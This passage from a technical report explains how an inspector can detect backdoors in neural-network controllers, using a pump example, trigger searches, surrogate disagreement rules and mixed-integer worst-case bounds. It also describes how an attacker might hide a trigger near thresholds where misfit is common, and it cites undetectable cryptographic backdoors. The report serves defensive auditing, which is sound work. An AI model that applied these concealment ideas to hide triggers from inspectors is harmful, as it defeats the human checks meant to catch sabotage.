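Searches have found some backdoors in policies without using a surrogate. *Plan2Cleanse* counts a sequence of movements as a trigger if it gives the backdoored agent a low return. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) used a similar approach on simulated robots with backdoors triggered by sequences of an opponent's movements. Over 500 random starting conditions, its chance of finding a trigger within 2,000 training iterations was at least 11.6% for an ant-like robot and 36.6% for a humanoid one. It found no triggers in clean agents.

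The sequences it found weren't necessarily the true triggers, but they had similar effects. In a comparison of defenses, *BehaviorGuard* attributes the poor results of two older methods to inaccurate reconstruction of the trigger. An approximate trigger is more useful to an inspector than to someone trying to repair the network, because an inspector can reject the controller after finding any input that reliably causes the harmful command.

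Searches that work only by running the network also have a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier whose backdoor activates only if the input contains a valid digital signature, which requires a secret key to produce. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. A surrogate doesn't avoid this limit, because at best it is a perfect copy of the original classifier.

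A digital signature takes hundreds of bits, too many to fit in two pump readings of a few digits each. It could fit in a camera image or a long list of sensor readings if the attacker could control their exact values. An inspector with the weights can look for the part of the network that checks the signature. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer and random features that no efficient method can detect, even from the weights and training data. Reading an exact rewrite of the network wouldn't help there either, since the rewrite comes from the same weights.

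### Grouping disagreements into regions

A long list of disagreements is easier to judge once the inspector has grouped them. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called DeltaXplainer. It labels each example 1 if two classifiers disagree and 0 if they agree, fits a decision tree to those labels, and prints the branches that predict disagreement as rules. Each rule describes a box in the input space, such as a salary above one value and an age below another.

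In a test on synthetic loan data, four such rules described where a model and its retrained version differed. Each rule covered 1% to 2% of the examples. Smaller differences were harder to capture. The table shows results for two models of electricity-market data that differed only slightly. Recall is the share of disagreements that the rules covered.

| Minimum share of examples in a leaf | Average number of rules | Recall |
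|---|---|---|
| none | 61.5 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 31.9 | 40% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 25% |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 16% |
| 10% | 0 | – |

Larger leaves give fewer rules to read, but the rules miss more of the disagreements. Even with no minimum leaf size, only 39% of the examples the rules flagged were real disagreements, so the inspector should confirm each rule by running both models on new states that the rule covers.

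### Telling a trigger from a poor fit

Suppose the pump controller also has a legitimate rule that stops the pump below 2 m so that it doesn't run dry. The surrogate has learned this rule but put the threshold slightly too high, and it has missed the trigger completely.

```
if level < 2.05:
    speed = 0
else:
    speed = 0.1 * level
```

The network and the surrogate now disagree in two regions. In the strip between 2.00 and 2.05 m, the network runs the pump and the surrogate stops it. In the trigger square, the network stops the pump and the surrogate runs it. Of 10,000 random states, about 50 would fall in the strip and 4 in the square. DeltaXplainer's method could put a separate box around each region, though a minimum leaf size of 10 states would remove the square's box.

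Four proposed comparisons could help the inspector tell the strip from the square, though nobody appears to have tested them on a backdoored control policy. The simulation results in the table assume that inflow raises the level by 5 cm a minute, the pump at full speed lowers it by 10 cm a minute, the controller issues one command per second, and the pressure stays constant.

| Check | Misfit: 2.03 m, 6 bar | Trigger: 7.1 m, 3.1 bar |
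|---|---|---|
| Network's command | 0.203 | 0 |
| Surrogate's command | 0 | 0.71 |
| Gap after refitting with the same number of rules | disappears | remains |
| Shape of the region | strip 5 cm wide, at every pressure | square, 0.2 m by 0.2 bar |
| Distance from the surrogate's threshold | 0.02 m | 5.05 m |
| Network's commands 0.2 m lower and higher | 0 and 0.223 | 0.69 and 0.73 |
| Network's commands 0.2 bar lower and higher | 0.203 and 0.203 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
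| Level after 10 minutes, network | 2.31 m | 7.20 m |
| Level after 10 minutes, surrogate | 2.32 m | 6.90 m |
| Pump starts in 10 minutes, network | 0 | about 150 |
| Pump starts in 10 minutes, surrogate | 1 | 0 |

**Refitting.** The inspector collects new states near the disagreement and refits the surrogate. With enough states near 2 m, CART moves the threshold from 2.05 to almost exactly 2.00, and the misfit disappears without any new rules. But no position of that one threshold can reproduce the trigger square. The number of rules must stay fixed, because a tree that can grow will eventually copy the trigger too, closing both gaps. The result is less clear if the network's ordinary behavior is curved, since a tree needs more leaves to follow a curve. Each extra split should then reduce an ordinary gap a little, while the gap at a trigger may hardly change until the tree isolates the region,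 then close all at once.

Disagreements caused by poor fit tend to lie along the surrogate's thresholds, where its command changes too early or too late. The strip lies beside the threshold at 2.05 m and extends across all pressures. The trigger square is 5 m from the threshold and bounded on every side. A compact region far from any threshold is more suspicious, though a surrogate that is too simple can also cause one by missing a legitimate exception.

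**Neighboring commands.** This check uses only the network. At 2.03 m, the network's command of 0.203 is close to its commands at a slightly higher level and at slightly different pressures. It differs sharply only from the command below 2 m, where the network does switch. At 7.1 m and 3.1 bar, the command of 0 differs by about 0.7 from the commands in all four directions. A fixed distance of 0.2 works here because the trigger is small. For a trigger of unknown size, the inspector would have to try several distances, since the network would also output 0 at a test point still inside the trigger region.

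**Simulated consequences.** Ten minutes after the misfit, the two levels differ by less than 1 cm. After the trigger, they differ by 30 cm, which might still look minor to someone who compared only the end states. The harm is visible in the number of pump starts, because with the network in control, the level rises to 7.2 m in two minutes and then hovers there while the pump repeatedly switches on and off. An inspector should therefore measure what can damage the plant during the whole run, such as pump starts, peak pressure or overflow, rather than rely on the final level or a reward function that leaves out wear.

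A simulation can also show a failure that no controller could have prevented. Kang and colleagues exclude such cases by counting a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeds from the same starting condition. A surrogate is a poor choice for this second policy because it learned from the suspect network. For the pump, a simple rule written by an engineer would do.

An attacker who expected these checks could place the trigger where misfit is common. Suppose the network stopped the pump between 2.0 and 2.3 m, but only at pressures between 3.0 and 3.2 bar. The disagreement would resemble misfit because it would touch the threshold, the network's neighboring commands below 2 m would also be 0, and the gap in speed would be only about 0.2. But refitting with the same number of rules would leave most of the gap, and the disagreement would cover only a narrow band of pressures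 instead of all of them. An inspector who dismissed every disagreement near a threshold would miss the trigger.

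## Can the largest possible disagreement be computed?

The largest disagreement between a network and its surrogate can be computed if the network is small and uses ReLU units, and the surrogate consists of linear tests and linear formulas. An optimization solver can then calculate it over a whole range of readings without sampling any states. Control engineers have done this for networks with several dozen units, to check them against control laws they already trusted. Nobody appears to have published such a calculation for a suspect network and its own surrogate.

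### Why a grid can't settle the question

A grid with 100 values for each of k sensors has 100ᵏ states. The times below assume a computer that compares the two controllers at a million states per second.

| Sensors | States in the grid | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 16 | 10³² | 3 billion billion years |

Even the two-sensor grid can miss a trigger region of 0.05 m by 0.05 bar, because its points for the pump are about 0.1 apart. To rule out a missed trigger, an inspector needs a limit on how fast the difference between the controllers can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. The difference between the one-line surrogate and the eight-unit ReLU version of the pump controller can change by 100 per meter and 100 per bar at the edge of the trigger square. To be sure that it grows by no more than 0.1 between a grid point and any nearby state,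 the inspector needs a spacing of 0.001, which means checking 100 million states for only two readings.

Smoother controllers need fewer points. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to train a network to stay within a chosen error of a known control law, so nobody has to check the error afterwards. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) derives such a guarantee from Lipschitz bounds and from how densely the training data cover the range, and demonstrates it on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. These methods suit developers who train the network themselves. But an inspector receives a finished network, and a narrow trigger makes it so steep that the guarantee would require extremely dense data.

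### The worst case as an optimization problem

The worst-case error is the largest difference between network and surrogate over a stated range of readings, X:

worst-case error = max over all x in X of |network(x) − surrogate(x)|

For the pump, X could be every combination of a level from 0 to 10 m and a pressure from 0 to 10 bar. If a controller gives several commands, disagreement is usually measured as the largest difference in any one of them. Unlike fidelity, the worst-case error doesn't depend on how often a state occurs. The one-line pump surrogate has a fidelity of 99.96% over the full range, but its worst-case error is 0.72, on a scale where 1 is full speed.

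*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) defines the same quantity for any two models and calls it the maximum deviation. The paper recommends a range that covers every input the model might conceivably face, including very unlikely ones such as a human body temperature of 27°C. This is good advice for an inspector too, because an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs naturally.

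### Encoding a ReLU unit and a tree split

Solvers are good at the linear programs described earlier, and a ReLU unit can be written as linear constraints once it is fixed as on or off. A binary variable, which must be either 0 or 1, can represent that choice. A problem that mixes binary and ordinary variables in linear constraints is called a mixed-integer linear program.

One of the eight units in the pump controller is b = max(0, level − 7.2). For levels between 0 and 10 m, the sum inside lies between −7.2 and 2.8, and these constraints describe the unit exactly:

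```
b >= 0
b >= level - 7.2
b <= 2.8 * on
b <= level - 7.2 + 7.2 * (1 - on)
on is 0 or 1
```

If `on` is 1, the second and fourth lines force b to equal level − 7.2, and the first requires a level of at least 7.2 m. If `on` is 0, the first and third lines force b to be 0, and the second requires a level of at most 7.2 m.

A tree split works in a similar way. The surrogate in the earlier example stops the pump below 2.05 m and otherwise sets the speed to 0.1 times the level. With `left` equal to 1 for the lower branch, the constraints are:

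```
level <= 2.05 + 7.95 * (1 - left)
level >= 2.05 * (1 - left)
tree >= 0
tree <= 1 - left
tree >= 0.1 * level - left
tree <= 0.1 * level
left is 0 or 1
```

At exactly 2.05 m the constraints allow both branches, so the solver uses whichever gives the larger difference. This can only make the answer more cautious. The whole problem is then:

```
maximize    tree - network
subject to  0 <= level <= 10
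            0 <= pressure <= 10
            the constraints for every ReLU unit
            the constraints for every tree split
```

For each command, the solver maximizes the tree's output minus the network's, then the network's output minus the tree's. The larger result is the worst-case error for that command, so a controller with m commands needs 2m runs.

Networks with smooth units such as tanh fit this form only after their curves are approximated with straight segments, as mentioned earlier, and the inspector has to add the approximation error to the final result.

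Controllers that choose from a list of commands need a different objective, because two commands either match or don't. Almost any tree misplaces some boundary slightly, so a search for a mismatch would nearly always find one. Wei and colleagues compare the models' numerical scores instead. An inspector could look for the largest margin by which the network scores its own command above the surrogate's, although an attacker may have influenced those scores, as with the confidence rankings described earlier.

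### How a solver reaches the answer

With n binary variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, too many to try one by one. The standard method, branch and bound, starts by relaxing the problem by letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve. It allows every real state and some impossible ones, so its maximum can't be smaller than the true maximum.

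In the pump example, the relaxed constraints let unit b output up to 1.99 at a level of 7.1 m, where its real output is 0. For the eight-unit controller and the one-line surrogate, the first relaxed solution gives a gap of 0.905. The solver then branches on unit g, which detects the trigger. The network and the surrogate agree everywhere when g is off, but when g is on the largest gap is 0.720, at a level of 7.203 m and a pressure between 3.0 and 3.2 bar. The real network has that gap in that state, so the solver stops after one branching. It has found a trigger that covers 0.04% of the range without relying on signs of it in the surrounding states.

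Larger networks take many more branchings, and the solver may run out of time. It then reports two numbers. The lower bound is the largest gap it has found in an actual state. The upper bound is the largest gap that it has not yet ruled out. If an inspector wants to know about gaps above 0.1, the possible outcomes include these:

| Lower bound | Upper bound | What the inspector knows |
|---|---|---|
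| 0.02 | 0.08 | No gap in the range exceeds 0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | At least one state has a gap of 0.40, and larger gaps may exist |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | A gap as large as the pump's trigger is still possible |

The first result is a complete proof for this purpose, even though the solver stopped early. The second gives the inspector a state to examine. The small lower bound in the third does not rule out a large disagreement. The heuristic searches described earlier can produce only lower bounds, however long they run.

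The solver can close the gap between the two bounds faster if it starts with tight limits on each unit. In the pump controller, g depends on the sum of four other units. The lowest possible input to g is −1,379, because the level can't be below 7.0 m and above 7.2 m at once, and the pressure can't be beyond both of its limits at once. Adding up the four units' separate maximums ignores this and gives a looser limit of −1,959. With the tighter limit, the first relaxed answer drops from 0.905 to 0.882. The effect can be much larger in a deep network, where loose limits on one layer make the limits on the next even looser.

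### Results for known control laws

The published calculations come from model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller predicts the next few steps of the system it controls, works out the best sequence of commands, gives the first one and starts again. This is slow, so engineers train networks to imitate it and want proof that the imitation is close enough. For a linear system with the usual quadratic objective, the MPC law is piecewise-linear, and a mixed-integer program can describe it exactly.

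*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) tested the method on two, three or four masses joined by springs and dampers. These systems have four to eight state variables and up to three commands, each limited to the range −1 to 1. The networks had 41 to 73 units, including the outputs. The worst-case errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.283, and each took 13 seconds to 35 minutes to compute on a laptop. The number of commands affected the time more than the number of state variables did. Giving the smallest system a second command raised the time from 13 to 225 seconds.

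All the errors were below the largest error for which Fabiani and Goulart could prove that the plant would settle near its target. They point out that an adversarially chosen error even slightly above that limit could conceivably prevent this. The later paper *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) extends the method to plants whose behavior is partly uncertain and to trusted controllers other than MPC. The reference controller only has to be piecewise-linear, and a tree with linear leaves meets that condition except for its jumps.

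*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) studies a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage, and one command between 0 and 1. Each copy of the controller was trained on 5,000 states spread evenly over the usable range. The first copy's command was off by as much as 0.24, at zero current and 6.79 volts, close to the upper voltage limit of 7. For the second copy, they designed a model predictive control (MPC) law that tolerates command errors of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two layers of 50 units to copy it. The network's worst-case error was 0.073, which is within that tolerance, so it inherits the law's guarantees.

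Schwan and colleagues found in further tests that the solve time grew exponentially with the number of layers and units per layer, since every unit adds a binary variable. But sampling isn't necessarily faster. They cite an earlier statistical check on a problem of similar size that took about 500 hours to reach 99% confidence.

Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, measured how much tightening the limits helps. They trained 100 networks of each of two shapes, both with 60 hidden units, to control a plant with four state variables and two commands. The solver had one hour per network on a server.

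| Network | Limits on the units | Solved within an hour | Average solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers of 10 | simple intervals | 67 of 100 | 1,238 seconds |
| Six layers of 10 | tightest possible | 73 of 100 | 885 seconds |
| One layer of 60 | simple intervals | 19 of 100 | 2,173 seconds |
| One layer of 60 | tightest possible | 25 of 100 | 1,820 seconds |

The averages cover only the networks that the solver finished with every method of setting limits, so they understate the typical time. Calculating the tightest limits took about five seconds for the deep networks and less than one for the wide ones. That was clearly worthwhile, but even with 60 units, the solver still failed to finish for about a quarter of the deep networks and three-quarters of the wide ones.

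Sosnin and Tsay attribute much of this difficulty to the MPC law, not the network. Limits on four state variables and two commands over nine predicted steps add roughly 100 either-or choices to the program. In a second experiment, they predicted the plant's state after four steps under the network's control, a problem with four copies of the network but no MPC law. The solver finished this problem for all 100 wide networks, taking an average of 8 to 76 seconds, depending on the limits.

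### Using the method on a suspect network

In these papers, the network is a copy of a control law that engineers trust. An inspector looking for a backdoor instead has a suspect network and a readable copy of it. The same calculation finds the largest disagreement between them, and it may be easier because a tree with 20 leaves has only 19 splits and so adds far fewer binary variables than an MPC law does. This is an inference from Sosnin and Tsay's timings, and nobody appears to have tested it.

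Wei and colleagues come closest to this kind of audit. They compare a model with a reference that people regard as safe, such as a readable model that experts have checked. If both are ordinary decision trees, the maximum deviation is easy to find, because each leaf has one output and a program only has to compare the leaves that overlap, at most 400 pairs for two trees of 20 leaves each. Wei and colleagues leave methods tailored to neural networks to future work, along with ways to use readable approximations of a model. Their case studies, including one on mortgage approval, involve prediction rather than control.

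They also warn that a large deviation isn't necessarily a safety risk, since one model may have captured a useful pattern that the other missed. They therefore consider the inputs that produce the largest deviation as important as its size. Fidelity and reward don't identify these inputs. In 2023, Chang and colleagues described as an open problem how to measure well how closely a distilled model matches its network. For an inspector, worst-case error is a strong candidate for this measure, but only if a solver can handle the network.

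Network size is likely to be the main limit. A policy for a walking robot may well have two layers of 256 units, which means 512 binary variables before the inspector adds the surrogate. Exact conversion into a tree might help with smaller networks. Chang and colleagues found that checking the converted tree instead of the original network was up to 21 times faster for mountain car and about twice as fast for cart-pole. However, they checked the behavior of a single controller, not its distance from a second one.

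### What a small bound proves

Suppose a solver proves that a pump controller never differs from the one-line program by more than 0.05, for levels of 0 to 10 m and pressures of 0 to 10 bar. The speed is then always at least 0.1 times the level, minus 0.05, so the controller can't stop the pump at any level above 0.5 m. That holds for every state in the range, including those no test has reached. A backdoor could still exist, but it could change the speed by at most 0.05 from the program's output.

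The harm a change of 0.05 could do depends on the plant. In Schwan and colleagues' second example, the plant could tolerate errors of 0.1, and the network's error was at most 0.073. If engineers can show that a plant stays safe under the readable rules despite errors of a certain size, and the bound is smaller than that size, no hidden behavior within the range can make the plant unsafe in the way they analyzed.

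A small bound doesn't show that the rules are safe. The four-line program from the start of the report matches the backdoored controller almost everywhere, and the harmful rule is plainly visible in it. An inspector who checked only the bound would approve the backdoor.

The proof also covers only readings within the chosen range, so a range that ends at 10 bar excludes a trigger at 25. The inspector can extend the range to 50 bar without more samples, but the solver will start from looser limits. Networks often behave strangely on readings far beyond their training data, so a wider range may bring many large differences unrelated to sabotage. The range check described earlier is usually simpler. The proof also doesn't cover triggers that unfold over several steps, unless the state includes the past readings they depend on.

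### When the largest gap isn't the trigger

A solver returns the largest gap, which may be a harmless error in the surrogate. Suppose the backdoored pump controller also has a legitimate rule that protects the pump from damage by stopping it when the inlet pressure falls below 1 bar. The surrogate is a tree with five leaves. It sets the pressure threshold slightly too high, at 1.05 bar, and uses a constant speed in each of four ranges of level.

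```
if pressure < 1.05:  speed = 0
elif level < 2.5:    speed = 0.125
elif level < 5.0:    speed = 0.375
elif level < 7.5:    speed = 0.625
else:                speed = 0.875
```

At 10 m and 1.02 bar, the network runs the pump at full speed, while the tree turns it off. This gap of 1.0 is larger than any the trigger produces, so the solver reports this state. An inspector who recognized it as a misplaced threshold and looked no further would miss the backdoor.

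As a remedy, Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding the worst state to the training data and retraining the surrogate. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) proposes an active-learning framework for surrogates with guaranteed worst-case errors. According to the paper, the guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which becomes difficult as the number of inputs grows. For the pump, retraining would move the threshold close to 1 bar, and the gap of 1.0 would disappear.

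Refinement can't remove every error at a threshold. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so at 10 m its speed must climb from 0 to 1 across some narrow band of pressure, while the tree jumps from 0 to 0.875 at a single point. Whatever the network's speed is at that point, the tree is wrong by at least 0.44 on one side of it. The trigger's gap of 0.625 is still larger. But if the backdoor slowed the pump to 0.3 instead of stopping it, the gap would be only 0.325, and the solver would keep reporting the threshold instead of the trigger.

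Refining the levels has a drawback too, because it makes the tree larger. To reduce the ordinary error of constant leaves from 0.125 to 0.01, the tree would need 50 ranges of level instead of four. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (2025) notes that, for control laws in general, a tree may have to divide the inputs very finely to be accurate. It puts nonlinear formulas in the leaves instead, but a mixed-integer linear program can't represent most of those exactly. A larger tree may also copy the trigger, as described earlier.

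The inspector can also exclude a region once the gap there has been explained. Requiring the pressure to be either below 0.98 or above 1.01 bar takes one more binary variable, and the solver then finds the largest gap outside the excluded strip. An attacker could put a trigger in the strip, so it should be narrow and needs its own check. For instance, the solver could confirm that the network's speed there stays between 0 and 0.1 times the level.

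A third approach is to solve a separate problem for each leaf of the tree, so that a large error in one leaf can't hide a smaller one in another. The table shows the largest gap in each leaf before and after the inspector corrects the threshold and excludes the strip.

| Leaf | Original tree | Threshold corrected, strip excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure below the threshold | 1.0 | 0 |
| Level 0 to 2.5 m | 0.125 | 0.125 |
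| Level 2.5 to 5 m | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Level 5 to 7.5 m | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Level 7.5 to 10 m | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If the correct speed varies by 0.25 within a leaf, a constant speed must be wrong by 0.125 at the ends, and three of the leaves have exactly this error. The error in the leaf from 5 to 7.5 m is five times as large, and the solver also returns a state inside the trigger region where it occurs. The weaker backdoor, with a gap of 0.325, would also be noticeable here.

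Separate problems are also easier to solve. In the leaf for levels above 7.5 m, the units that respond to levels below 7.0 m are always off and those that respond to levels above 7.2 m are always on, so the solver can drop their binary variables. Several computers can work on different leaves at once. If one leaf runs out of time, the proofs for the others still hold, and the inspector knows which part of the range remains unchecked.

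The three approaches fit together in one procedure:

```
for each leaf:
    repeat:
        find the largest gap and the state where it occurs
        if the upper bound is within the tolerance: stop
        run both controllers there and judge the difference
        if the surrogate is wrong: refit it or exclude a narrow strip
        if the network is wrong: record the fault and exclude its region
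```

Excluding a confirmed fault matters because a network could have a second backdoor with a smaller gap. For a small controller like the pump's, the procedure should end with either a list of faults or a proof that none above the tolerance remain. Larger networks have no such assurance, and theory allows for backdoors that no efficient search can find.
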